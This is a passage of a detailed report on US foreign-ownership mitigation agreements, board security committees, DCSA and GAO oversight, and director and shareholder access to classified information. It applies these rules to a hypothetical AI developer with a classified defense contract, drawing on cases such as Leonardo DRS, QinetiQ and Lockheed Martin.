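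Section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 exempted certain US subsidiaries under special security agreements from the requirement. An exempt subsidiary's parent companies, all the way up to the ultimate owner, must be located in countries that US law includes in the "national technology and industrial base". These were originally Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, and Congress later added New Zealand.

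Japan is not on the list, so the example company would need a determination if its Japanese investor held 55 percent. A British owner with the same stake could avoid one if it had no parent company outside the listed countries. The company would still need the special security agreement and its outside directors.

### Proxy agreements and voting trusts

A foreign-owned company can avoid national interest determinations if its owner gives up control through a proxy agreement or a voting trust. Under a proxy agreement, the owner transfers its voting rights to proxy holders. Under a voting trust, the owner transfers both its voting rights and legal title to its shares to trustees. Neither arrangement limits the classified information the company can receive or the contracts it can compete for.

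All the proxy holders or trustees join the board, and DCSA's template provides for three. Only they can elect the other directors, and a proxy agreement allows no inside directors. The company must also be viable as a business independent of its owner. An AI developer that relied on its foreign parent for most of its computing power might struggle to meet that condition.

The owner is left with the financial benefits of its shares and a say in a few major decisions. The regulation allows an agreement to require the owner's approval for matters such as:

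- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging its assets or shares
- merging, consolidating or reorganizing the company
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy.

This list protects the value of the owner's investment but does not cover the choice of directors, chief executive or customers. The owner could block a sale of the company, for example, but not a contract to help select military targets. The two sides may still consult each other where the law and the agreement allow.

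If the Japanese investor held 55 percent of the votes in the example company, the three proxy holders would normally have enough votes to elect the whole board. They could choose a small board of themselves, the chief executive and the president. The investor's own nominee would have to leave. The proxy holders could also outvote the remaining shareholders, including any American founders, even though they might own no shares themselves.

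The following table compares this board with the earlier ones, using the seven-member version for the special security agreement.

| Japanese stake and agreement | Directors | Cleared directors | Cleared directors who are not executives | Investor's nominees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent, no agreement yet | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 percent, security control agreement | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 55 percent, special security agreement | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
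| 55 percent, proxy agreement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Unusually, proxy holders can both be cleared for the work and replace the people in charge of it. They are therefore well placed to catch a chief executive who misleads the board about a classified program, as long as the agency running the program gives them access.

These directors are a weaker check on the government, because DCSA approves their appointments and they cannot serve without clearances. A developer worried that an agency will misuse its models is unlikely to get much help from directors whom the government approved for their reliability in protecting secrets.

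Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a say in the company and could press it to refuse dangerous military work, but would have to do so without seeing classified evidence. A proxy agreement would remove the owner's influence. That would end this pressure if the owner were the shareholder most concerned about safety, but it could make the company safer if the owner cared only about profit or served a hostile government.

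### Who can serve as an outside director or proxy holder

Outside directors, proxy holders and voting trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States. They need a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's facility clearance. New appointees must be "completely disinterested individuals" with no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA can consider how many other boards they sit on and how long they have served.

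Under the regulation, outside directors must be able to keep the foreign owner separate from the company's classified work, while proxy holders and trustees must be able to insulate the owner from the whole company.

These conditions are much stricter than the usual tests for an independent director. A former employee who left years ago could often qualify as independent under stock exchange rules but would fail the ban on previous involvement. An AI safety researcher whom the company once paid to test its models would probably fail it too. A researcher with no ties to the company could qualify, but would need a clearance and DCSA's confidence.

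A trust that elects directors could try to find candidates who meet both its own standards and the government's. It would have to look beyond the people who know the company best, and DCSA could still reject its choice.

Outside directors and proxy holders can stay for a long time because the regulation does not count their service under an agreement as previous involvement that would disqualify them from serving again.

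### The proxy agreement at Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS, an American defense electronics company listed on Nasdaq, has published its proxy agreement. The Italian defense group Leonardo owned 71.3 percent of the company in March 2026, and the Italian state held about 30.2 percent of Leonardo's voting power, according to Leonardo DRS's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the annual document that companies send shareholders before a vote.

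DRS seems to have ended up with a stricter arrangement than its buyer first proposed. When Leonardo, then called Finmeccanica, agreed to buy DRS in 2008, the two companies said they would propose a special security agreement, according to the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch. By February 2021 DRS had permission to operate under an interim proxy agreement. DCSA approved the final version in March 2025, according to Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), which includes the text. The agreement was still in force in April 2026.

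#### Who sits on the board

Leonardo's American holding company chooses the proxy holders, and DCSA must approve new ones. There are five, more than in DCSA's template, and they hold a majority of the nine board seats. All five are former senior US officials:

- Frances Townsend, who chairs the board, was President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser.
- George Casey was chief of staff of the US Army.
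- Kenneth Krieg ran weapons buying at the Defense Department.
- Louis Brothers was an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and later ran BigBear.ai, an AI company.
- Reuben Jeffery was an under secretary for economic affairs and worked on the staff of the National Security Council.

The other four directors are the chief executive and three people who are not proxy holders. The proxy holders select all four from candidates whom Leonardo's holding company proposes, so the foreign owner has more influence over the choice of chief executive than the standard vetoes alone would give it. Leonardo itself has no representative on the board.

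If the example company's board had the same proportions, five proxy holders could sit with the chief executive, the president and the two cleared independent directors. All nine directors would then have clearances, and the board would be much better informed than the current one. But the investor's nominee, the other non-citizen and the three excluded Americans would lose their seats.

#### How independent the proxy holders are

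Leonardo can remove a proxy holder on its own only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice. With DCSA's approval, it can also remove one for violating the agreement, which includes failing to protect Leonardo's legitimate economic interests. It cannot remove a proxy holder simply for disagreeing with Leonardo.

Leonardo's holding company approves the directors' pay. Under the agreement, that pay can rise but not fall while they serve, so the owner cannot punish a proxy holder by cutting it. Townsend and Krieg have both been directors since 2009. After 17 years, a proxy holder may know the company well enough to challenge its managers, but may also have become close to them.

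The agreement requires proxy holders to act in what they believe to be the US national interest and, where it does not conflict with that, in the best interests of the company and its shareholder. If an AI developer signed the same terms, its proxy holders would have to put their view of the national interest ahead of the company's commercial interests, and probably ahead of its safety mission too. They could still conclude that a dangerous system was against the national interest.

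#### What Leonardo can still block

The proxy holders need Leonardo's written approval for certain decisions, including mergers, dissolution, bankruptcy, borrowing beyond an agreed limit, and selling or licensing defense technology outside the normal course of business. They also need it for most purchases and sales if one deal exceeds 2 percent of the previous year's revenue, or if a year's deals together exceed 5 percent. A vote taken without a required approval is void.

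In July 2026, Leonardo DRS (2026), an American defense contractor, announced that it would buy Raft, which makes AI and data software for national security customers, for $450 million. DRS's figures for 2025 imply revenue of about $3.5 billion, so the price is well above the threshold of 2 percent of revenue, which would be about $70 million. Under the terms published in 2025, DRS's parent, which is partly owned by the Italian state, could have blocked the purchase.

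Leonardo can request the actions on the list as well as refuse them. If it makes a request in writing, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to approve it, subject to the law and the companies' other agreements. That could allow Leonardo to start a sale or merger. Under a separate cooperation agreement, DRS also needs the consent of Leonardo's holding company to create new classes of stock, change its auditor or leave a stock exchange.

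DRS must also follow Leonardo's group policies on matters such as finance, compliance and ethics, as far as the proxy agreement and American law allow. An AI developer's foreign parent might use a similar clause to apply a group-wide policy on safety testing. But if the policy forbade a particular military use, the proxy holders could treat it as an attempt to influence classified contracts, and they would have to report that attempt to DCSA.

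If someone seriously breaks the agreement, the US government can cancel DRS's classified contracts, transfer them to another company at DRS's expense, revoke DRS's facility clearance, or bar it from all federal contracts.

### How many companies use each agreement

In a 2014 rule on foreign ownership, the Department of Defense gave figures for calendar year 2011 on the four agreements that put new people on a company's board.

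| Agreement | Companies | Needed Secret access | Needed Top Secret access | Average number of new directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Special security agreement | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Proxy agreement | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Voting trust | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

All nine companies with proxy agreements needed Top Secret access, compared with four of the 16 with special security agreements. This fits the incentives in the rules, since an owner has less reason to give up its votes if the company works only with Secret information, which the company can usually access under a special security agreement without a national interest determination. None of the companies used a voting trust, probably because the owner would have to give up legal title and the company would get no more access than under a proxy agreement.

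The figures are old and may be incomplete. The department used them to estimate its spending that year on investigating outside directors and proxy holders, so they might cover only new agreements. They total 30 companies, far fewer than ISI Defense's more recent count of about 920 facilities, though that count may include plans that consist only of a board resolution.

Companies under a security control agreement have two outside directors on average, so the example company probably should not count on adding only one. With two, its board would have 11 members, six of them cleared.

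### Clearances without a mitigation agreement

In exceptional circumstances, a company that cannot or will not accept any of these measures may still get a limited clearance for a single contract if the agency that wants the work tells DCSA that access is essential. The United States must normally have an industrial security agreement with the foreign owner's country, but DCSA can waive this requirement if there is a compelling need.

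Under such a clearance, key management personnel other than the facility security officer can be citizens of the owner's country if that country's government vouches for them. If the example company were mostly Japanese-owned, it might be able to keep a Japanese chief executive who could not run it under an ordinary clearance. Officials must still follow US policy on what they may disclose to foreigners.

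The regulation does not allow a limited clearance for proscribed information when a foreign government has ownership or control of the company, and it sets no minimum stake. If DCSA counted the Gulf fund's 6 percent, the company could not use a limited clearance for Top Secret work, even though the fund has no votes.

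## Running the company under a foreign-ownership agreement

Once a company signs a mitigation agreement, it has to keep its foreign owner away from classified work while still doing business with that owner. The NISPOM rule makes a committee of the company's board responsible for this, and DCSA checks the committee's work every year.

### The government security committee

Any agreement that puts government-approved directors on the board requires a permanent government security committee. Under the eCFR text, its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, plus any cleared directors who are company officers. DCSA can approve a different membership.

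The committee must ensure that the company obeys laws and regulations and maintains policies for protecting classified information. If someone breaks those policies, the committee must ensure that the company promptly investigates and reports any confirmed violation. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, a web page from 2020, calls for the committee to meet every quarter and to ensure that the company follows export control laws and "doesn't take action deemed adverse to performance on classified contracts".

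That last duty could bring the committee into conflict with the rest of the board. The committee might have to oppose a vote to restrict military use of the company's models, or report the vote to DCSA.

The committee also has some control over the facility security officer, who advises it, attends its meetings and works under its authority. Managers select the officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. A chief executive therefore cannot replace an officer for reporting too many violations unless the chair agrees.

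Under a security control agreement with one outside director, the example company's committee would consist of the outside director, the chief executive and the president. The two independent directors who supervise the classified contract would not be members, because they are neither officers nor outside directors under the agreement. Unless DCSA approved a different membership, the executives would hold two of the three seats.

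| Agreement | Outside directors or proxy holders | Cleared executives |
|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement, one outside director | 1 | 2 |
| Security control agreement, two outside directors | 2 | 2 |
| Special security agreement | 3 | 2 |
| Proxy agreement | 3 | 2 |

Executives can therefore have the most weight on the committee when foreign ownership is lowest. This makes sense if the foreign investor is the only danger, since both executives are cleared Americans, but it is a poor way to catch misconduct by the executives. The company could ask DCSA to let the two independent directors join, which would leave the executives with two of the five seats. The company should also make sure that its agreement reserves the chair for an outside director, because the regulation does not.

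### What DCSA reviews each year

DCSA must meet with the committee at least once a year to discuss whether the company has complied with the agreement and the law, what practical problems the agreement has caused, and whether any security controls need to change.

The committee's chair also submits an annual report, which must describe:

- how the company is carrying out the agreement
- any changes to its security procedures, and the reasons for them
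- every breach, including accidental ones, and what the company did about it
- changes among its key managers and directors, and the reasons for them
- changes in its ownership or structure, such as a planned merger.

The government can learn more about a boardroom dispute from the report than most of the board knows. If both independent directors resigned over a classified program, the chair would have to tell DCSA why, but could not give the five excluded directors any classified reasons.

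DCSA uses the review to protect secrets and the performance of classified contracts. Neither this review nor DCSA's ordinary security reviews are designed to judge whether the work itself is wise or lawful. A director could argue that the reference to "applicable laws and regulations" covers the work, but the committee's listed duties are about security, and DCSA belongs to the department that orders much of the work. An AI developer that helped run an unlawful surveillance program could still get an excellent review if it protected every secret about the program.

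### The four supplementary plans

The agreement sets who sits on the board, while supplementary plans control the company's daily dealings with its foreign owner. Companies under any of these agreements need a technology control plan. DCSA can also require plans for electronic communications, affiliated operations and the location of facilities. DCSA does not treat the agreement as final until it has approved every required plan. The company can later revise a plan without renegotiating the agreement.

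Suppose the Japanese investor also owns an AI lab in Tokyo. The lab and the example company share a code repository, train models on the same computing clusters and lend each other researchers.

The technology control plan would limit what people who are not US citizens can see, including company employees with no connection to the investor. It might require distinctive badges, escorts for visitors from Tokyo, and a separate work area for the 100 engineers on the defense contract. If some of the shared code were export-controlled, the company would need government authorization before showing it to the lab's foreign researchers.

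The company's electronic communications plan would have to include a detailed diagram showing which networks the company shares with the investor and which ones the investor cannot reach. The plan would also cover firewalls, remote administration, monitoring, maintenance and separate email servers. A shared cluster would be hard to justify if administrators in Tokyo could control the machines remotely. The company might have to split the cluster, or at least give the lab its own section with separate accounts and administrators.

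The affiliated operations plan would cover services that the company and the lab provide to each other, directly or through an outside supplier. Joint training runs, borrowed researchers and a shared cloud contract could fall under it. Both the committee and DCSA must approve such services in advance, according to DCSA's web page. If the Tokyo lab tested the company's models for dangerous behavior, that would probably count as a service too. If so, the two executives on the three-member committee could block a safety test they found inconvenient.

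DCSA uses a facilities location plan to help decide whether the company is located too close to its foreign owner. The company and its owner generally cannot share an address, so the lab's American staff would probably have to move out of the company's headquarters. The regulation does not explain how this applies to two companies with servers in the same commercial data center, so an AI developer should ask DCSA before signing a long lease.

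#### Daily life under a proxy agreement

*FOCI* (Koleff, 2025), a briefing by the security director of the defense contractor Sparton DeLeon Springs, describes how strict these controls can become under a proxy agreement. The committee must individually approve each interaction with the foreign parent or its affiliates. Employees must arrange visits and calls seven days ahead, and need approval even to meet an affiliate's staff at a trade show. Visitors from an affiliate wear a foreign visitor's badge even if they are American. The company reviews emails with affiliates and cannot share a network with them or use software that the foreign parent developed or customized for it.

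These rules would make ordinary AI research very slow. Two engineers could not call each other on the day a training run failed. If the company used foreign-developed technology in its government work, it would have to tell the customer and might have to hand over the full source code.

Koleff also described a structure that places an American company between the foreign owner and the subsidiaries that do the most sensitive work. The American company has a special security agreement, and each subsidiary has a proxy agreement. The American company and its subsidiaries can share unclassified information much more freely with each other than with the foreign owner. But the American company needs approval from a subsidiary's committee before it helps manage that subsidiary's networks, evaluates its employees or deals directly with its customers.

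An AI developer could use this structure to keep its main research business under the milder agreement. But the parent would then find it harder to learn how the government was using its models, because it could not freely question the government or supervise the employees who could.

### Audits of the government's oversight

GAO audited the government's supervision of these agreements and published its findings in July 2005. The auditors visited nine of the 25 field offices of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor. They studied 27 contractors' files and visited eight of those contractors to interview executives, security staff and board members. The sample was not representative, so the audit could show what kinds of failures occurred but not how common they were.

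The agency relied on companies to report their own foreign ties, and some reported them late or not at all. One company hired a foreign national as its president, and the agency found out nine months later from the company's website. Another had a foreign national on its board for 15 months before GAO's auditors discovered it. A third, which a foreign buyer had acquired, appeared to keep its access to classified information for at least six months without any protective measure.

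Supervision was also weak after companies signed agreements. Two of the agency's representatives had not held the required annual meetings, one with a company under a proxy agreement and the other with a company under a security control agreement. Field offices disagreed about when to suspend a clearance. Staff said they lacked the training to understand complicated ownership structures and loans. The agency did not know how many companies were under protective measures, because it kept many of the records in paper files around the country.

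GAO made eight recommendations, mostly about collecting better data and supporting field staff. The Defense Department rejected seven and partly accepted the eighth. It argued that its process was adequate and that collecting more data would not protect classified information. GAO replied that the department had offered no evidence for this and was relying on "blind faith". GAO had the better argument because the department could not show that its agreements were keeping secrets from foreign owners, although GAO had not shown that any owners were obtaining them.

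GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reported that the agency had improved how it identified contractors with possible foreign influence, although officials still complained of limited resources. For its 2026 audit, GAO held focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff. It recommended giving them better analytic tools and consulting users more while developing a new data system. This time the department accepted all four recommendations.

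The work is unevenly spread across the country. Officials in DCSA's Mid-Atlantic region, one of four, told GAO that their region had about 45 percent of the facilities under FOCI, according to k4i's *DCSA's Regional Operators Lack the Analytic Tools to Properly Assess Industrial Security*. A nationwide staffing average could therefore hide a shortage where foreign ownership is most common.

In fiscal year 2025, DCSA recorded 815 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities across all contractors, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. Those totals combine companies with and without foreign owners, so they do not measure whether the agreements work.

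### The intrusions at QinetiQ North America

QinetiQ North America was an American defense contractor that worked on drones, satellites and military software. Its British parent, QinetiQ Group, owned all of it, but a proxy agreement approved by the US government limited the parent's control and influence, according to a lobbying disclosure filed with the US Senate.

Hackers linked to China's military broke into the American company's computers between 2007 and 2010. According to POGO's *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier*, by 2009 they had almost complete control of the computers in its drone and robotics division, and they stole about 20 gigabytes of data. The Japan Times' *China's cyberspies outwit model for James Bond's Q* (2013) reported that they compromised most or all of the company's research. At one point they got in through a flaw that was still unfixed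 months after it was identified.

The company had people with experience of protecting secrets. Former CIA director George Tenet sat on its board from 2006 to 2008, and former Pentagon intelligence chief Stephen Cambone ran a major division.

Outsiders learned the details of the QinetiQ breach largely because the activist group Anonymous hacked HBGary, a security firm helping QinetiQ, and leaked its emails in 2011. Schwartz (2013), in *China Tied To 3-Year Hack Of Defense Contractor*, noted that Bloomberg's investigation relied on those emails and on investigators QinetiQ had hired.

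These accounts do not establish what the British parent knew about the intrusions. A proxy agreement permits some consultation with the owner, so the parent could have heard about a breach of unclassified networks, and the case is weak evidence that the agreement kept it ignorant. If the agreement was in force throughout the intrusions, the parent could not have used its votes to replace the American company's directors in response.

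It is stronger evidence that separating a company from its owner does little to prevent theft by outsiders. The hackers came in through the network, which an agreement meant to limit British influence did not address. An AI developer could likewise meet every requirement concerning its Japanese investor and still have its models stolen by someone with no stake in the company.

### Boards designed by the government

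In *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018), law professor Andrew Verstein argued that these agreements turn company boards into instruments of national defense, a system he called "national security corporate governance". The government will not publish a list of the companies involved, so Verstein relied on public-records requests, archives and interviews with officials, lawyers and directors.

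In 2015 the government told Verstein that 393 companies had agreements that changed their boards. Of these, 76 had proxy holders and 317 had outside directors alongside the owner's representatives. Government-approved directors controlled or filled the board in 87 percent of cases. The total of 393 makes it more likely that the 30 agreements the Defense Department counted for 2011 were only that year's new ones.

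#### The costs to the company

Company law normally makes directors accountable to shareholders and gives all directors access to the same information. Verstein argued that the agreements weaken both principles. Owners can rarely remove a government-approved director, and a former senior official could not recall any removal in five years. Inside directors cannot see classified information even when they need it to understand the company's risks. Verstein described the government security committee as in some ways a "shadow board" that runs the company with the government in mind.

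The agreements can also reduce what a company is worth to a foreign buyer. In 1992 the French state-controlled company Thomson-CSF agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. Thomson expected a special security agreement, but the government insisted on a proxy agreement. Thomson withdrew, partly because it wanted a say in the pay and retention of the division's chief executive. The next-best offer was $385 million. Verstein treated the difference as a cost of the stricter agreement, but acknowledged that Thomson might have bid more because it hoped to obtain American secrets.

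An owner who gives up control may also avoid liability. Verstein cited a 2013 case in which a court found a foreign parent not liable for the wrongs of a contractor it wholly owned. The court relied on the mitigation agreement as evidence that the parent had too little influence over the contractor. If an AI model harmed someone, the developer's foreign parent could make the same argument.

#### The benefits to security

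Verstein found mixed evidence on whether the agreements protect secrets. About 19 percent of companies under FOCI received a "commendable" security rating in fiscal year 2014, compared with 17 percent of all facilities two years earlier. But in a 2011 government report, 1.7 percent of companies under FOCI had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 0.7 percent of other companies. Neither comparison isolates the effect of changing the board, because companies with foreign owners also face closer inspection and may be riskier to begin with.

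Some companies with agreements still broke the rules. The British-owned contractor BAE withheld security reports about the F-35 fighter from the government for two years, wrongly claiming they were legally privileged. As late as 2014, the Defense Department's inspector general called the process for tracking contractors' documents "cumbersome and inefficient".

Government-approved directors were not always independent of the foreign owner. Verstein recounted GAO's findings that one proxy holder ran a consulting firm that did substantial business with the foreign investor. Another became the company's chief executive at nearly six times a proxy holder's pay. Board posts can also reward former officials for friendly treatment of industry. Many outside directors once worked for the agency that approves them, and one director earned $50,000 for eight days' work a year.

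The owner usually nominates the outside directors and proxy holders, the company pays them, and DCSA expects them to serve the company's interests within the limits of national security. Given these conflicts, Verstein's term "government representatives" is too simple. An AI developer should ask who could end a director's career, as well as whom the agreement requires that director to serve.

#### Responses and alternatives

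Verstein's article does not appear to have drawn a direct reply. The Defense Department's 2005 answer to GAO comes closest to defending the system, but the department gave little evidence. Verstein acknowledged a better defense, which is that without these agreements the government might have to ban foreign-owned companies from classified work or trust them to follow the ordinary rules. The agreements let it buy foreign technology while keeping some control over the risk.

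Verstein recommended using these agreements less often but making them available for more kinds of company. Boeing, for example, is American-owned but depends heavily on foreign sales and suppliers, so its managers could face more foreign pressure than those of a small firm with a few Canadian shareholders. If the government accepted this argument, it could require approved directors at an AI developer that has no foreign owners but has large customers or data centers abroad.

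In *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy*, Parella and Reyes (2026) proposed relying more on company law, which they argued could align the incentives of many more companies with national security than executive orders or government investments do. A company's ordinary directors would then have to consider security as part of their oversight duties. At a cleared AI developer, however, many of those directors still could not see the classified work.

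The government has also begun to take power in companies directly. When President Trump approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share", a security that lets it veto decisions such as closing plants, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block a decision without having to persuade an outside director or proxy holder.

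## What uncleared directors and shareholders can be told

Directors of a Delaware company normally have a nearly unlimited right to see its records, but no company can extend that right to classified information. To supervise classified work, directors without clearances have to rely on unclassified facts, such as what the work costs, and on colleagues who can see the rest. Public shareholders usually get fewer of those facts, and later.

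### A director's right to information

If the example company were a Delaware corporation, each of its nine directors could ask for almost any record that helped them do their job, and could sue under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law if management refused.

In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, a hotel company claimed legal privilege to withhold documents from a director who had fallen out with the rest of the board. Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, decided that the company could not use privilege against its own director on those facts (Pileggi, 2013, *Chancery Rules on Rights of Director to Corporate Information*). The decision recognized three limits on a director's right to see privileged documents: directors can agree to restrictions in advance, the board can openly form a committee that takes its own legal advice, and a company can stop sharing its lawyers' advice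 with a director who has clearly become its opponent.

The same decision presumes that a shareholder with an acknowledged representative on the board may see whatever that representative sees. Unless an agreement prevents such sharing, the example company should assume that anything it gives the Japanese investor's nominee, including unclassified papers about the defense contract, could reach the investor.

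Courts seldom narrow a director's right to information. JD Supra's *Bizzari v. Suburban Waste Services Inc* describes a 2016 ruling that did so as "almost unprecedented". The director in that case wanted to use the records to compete with the company or harm it. In *Chammas v. NavLink*, also from 2016, the court distinguished corporate records from everyday business messages. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to ask for the records they need instead of "all communications".

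A company can waive its legal privilege to settle a dispute with a director, but it cannot decide for itself to share classified records, because the government controls classification. Anyone who shows classified information to a director who lacks a clearance or a need-to-know breaks federal rules and may commit a crime. The Court of Chancery could order a company to produce unclassified records about a contract, but as a state court it cannot grant a director a clearance.

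An uncleared director's best argument for seeing a record is therefore that all or part of it is unclassified. Classified documents normally carry a classification marking on each paragraph, so a cleared employee can often remove the classified passages and hand over the rest.

### The duty to oversee work a director cannot see

Delaware directors also have a duty to stay informed. They can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up the reporting system that *Caremark* requires, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

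*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) explains what the duty requires when one risk is central to the business. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the board itself had to try to monitor a "mission critical" risk.

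An AI developer's board would make a similar mistake if it treated an excellent DCSA security review as evidence that a model was safe for its task or that the task was lawful. The review checks only how the company protects secrets.

A court would probably not hold directors liable for failing to read documents they could not lawfully open, but it could still ask whether they had arranged for someone else to read them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, board committees and suitable experts, so the example company's five excluded directors could rely on the two cleared independent directors.

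The same protection covers reports from executives. If only the chief executive and the president held clearances, the other seven directors could probably rely on their reports too, at least at first, so the law does not force a board to get independent directors cleared. Relying on those reports would become harder to defend after a warning, such as a cleared engineer's complaint or a manager's unexplained resignation. The board might then need to send in someone both cleared and independent of the executives, and finding and clearing that person could take months.

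In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must also watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward. A security officer who discovered that an agency was misusing a model could tell only people who had clearances and needed to know. If the chief executive was the only director who met both conditions, and had approved the misuse, the officer could tell nobody else on the board.

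### Lockheed Martin's committee for classified business

Large defense contractors handle this problem by forming a committee of cleared directors. Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), which the company last amended on October 9, requires at least three members. They must have suitable clearances, meet the New York Stock Exchange's independence test, and not be officers or employees. At least one must sit on the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts.

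The committee has four members:

- Heather Wilson, the chair, is a former secretary of the Air Force.
- John Aquilino is a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific.
- John Donovan ran AT&T's communications business.
- Patricia Yarrington was Chevron's finance chief.

Unlike the government security committee required under some foreign-ownership agreements, Lockheed's committee exists to supervise the business, and no executive can join it.

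Under its charter, the committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of the classified business, the risks on particular programs, the security of staff and suppliers, and the results of government inspections. It also assesses how AI and autonomous systems affect classified programs. The committee can question managers, internal auditors and the outside audit firm, and can investigate anything within its remit. It must meet at least twice a year, including sessions without management.

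The charter does not mention whether customers use Lockheed's systems lawfully or wisely. The committee could raise the question under its power to review strategy, but an AI developer whose safety policy limits how customers use its models should include the subject in its own committee's charter.

The committee must report its actions at the next board meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level". The full board can revise most of those actions. An uncleared majority could therefore overturn a committee decision without being allowed to hear the reasons for it. The other directors would probably defer to the committee unless they had lost confidence in its members.

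Even the committee does not see everything. Its charter does not require it to keep continuous access to compartmented programs, and Lockheed asks the government for access when the committee needs it. This is sensible because Lockheed has many secret programs, and four part-time directors could not follow them all. But the committee can ask only about programs it knows exist, so it depends on managers to bring up the ones that need its attention.

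Cubic, a defense and transport technology company, has used a similar charter. It calls for reviews of classified programs with special operational or reputational risks, and for management reports on projects with significant performance, financial or reputational risks. The word "reputational" is useful to an AI developer because a profitable contract with no security violations could still involve a use of the model that would horrify the developer's customers and staff.

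The example company could not yet copy Lockheed's committee because it has only two cleared independent directors. It would need to get a third cleared and persuade DCSA and the customer that all three needed access to supervise the contract.

### What an uncleared board can still receive

A classified contract comes with instructions from the customer on which facts are classified. Much of the business information about the contract is often unclassified, and the company can share it with any director.

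| Subject | What an uncleared director can usually receive | What the company may have to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Contract value, costs, expected profit or loss | What particular sums buy, and sometimes the customer's name |
| Staffing | Number of people on the work, vacancies, turnover | What they do, and the names of those on some special programs |
| Contract terms | Unclassified limits on use, liability, rights to end the contract | Classified task descriptions and annexes |
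| Legal advice | Opinions based on unclassified facts, and who reviewed the rest | Advice that reveals the classified work |
| Incidents | Number, general severity, whether the company reported them | What leaked or what the model did |
| The model | Which version the company supplied, and its unclassified test results | The customer's prompts, the model's answers, and tests on classified data |

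What a company can tell uncleared directors and shareholders can vary by contract. For some special access programs, the government classifies even the existence of the work. Unclassified facts can also become classified when combined. The example company might be able to tell its board the contract's value, the number of engineers, or the city where they work, but not all three together if the combination revealed the customer's plans. A cleared employee therefore needs to check the board's papers as a whole.

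Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2023 says that the whole board hears about cyber incidents with a moderate or greater effect on the business, even if they are too small to matter to investors (Lockheed Martin, 2024). The classified committee receives briefings on the cybersecurity of classified programs, and the full board oversees other cybersecurity matters.

A board can also ask its cleared directors for short, regular answers that do not reveal the work. For example, they could answer "yes", "no" or "we cannot say" every quarter when asked whether they had received the access they requested, whether a cleared lawyer had reviewed the work, and whether all of it complied with the company's policy on use. Uncleared directors would learn little from a "yes", but a change from "yes" to "we cannot say" would give them a reason to act.

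Reporting a problem without naming the program works better at a company with many classified contracts. If Lockheed's committee reported one problem in its classified business, few directors could guess which program was involved. The example company has only one classified contract, so the same report would have to concern that contract, and the customer might classify that information. A small AI developer should agree with the customer on the wording of such reports before it signs the contract.

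### What companies must leave out of public filings

A company with publicly traded shares must regularly report its finances and main risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the reports. SEC Rule 0-6 bars classified information from these reports, and Rule 171 bars it from the documents that companies use to sell new shares.

The company is supposed to give the material to the responsible agency before filing, so the agency can learn what the company plans to tell its shareholders before the shareholders do. If the company leaves something out, it files a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending, and it may rely on that statement.

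These rules protect particular facts and do not exempt a whole program from financial reporting. If a secret aircraft program loses $1 billion and the amount is unclassified, the company must treat the loss like any other. Under accounting rules, a contractor must record the entire expected loss on a contract as soon as the estimated costs exceed the contract price. Defense companies call this a reach-forward loss.

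Companies also remain liable for fraud. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC's main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence, but can sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading. A contractor can usually stay silent about a classified program's technical problems, but it risks being sued if it tells investors the program is going well while its cleared managers know otherwise.

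#### The exemption from record-keeping duties

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3)(A) exempts anyone who cooperates with the head of a national security agency on that official's "specific, written directive", issued under the president's authority. The directive must set out the facts that justify it and expires after a year unless renewed in writing. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated the power to authorize such directives to the director of national intelligence.

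If an intelligence agency wanted to hide its payments to an AI developer, a valid directive would let the developer record the money under a false description without breaking section 13(b)(2). The developer's finance staff, and perhaps its outside auditors, might accept the entry as genuine.

The exemption does not cover the duty to file reports or the ban on fraud, and an agency's informal request for secrecy does not trigger it. A chief executive who told the finance department that a payment was classified, without a directive to rely on, would have no protection. Each agency head must keep a file of the directives and send a yearly summary to the intelligence committees of Congress, but the statute gives shareholders and uncleared directors no right to be told about them. An audit committee should at least have a cleared member who can ask whether the company is acting under a directive.

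### Lockheed's losses on a secret aircraft program

Lockheed's recent losses show how much a company can disclose about a program that it is not allowed to describe.

| Date | What Lockheed disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A loss of $80 million on a classified aeronautics program, because of unexpected costs |
| January 2025 | Losses on classified programs of $1.7 billion for the fourth quarter of 2024 and $2.0 billion for the full year |
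| July 22, 2025 | A further loss of $950 million on a classified aeronautics program |
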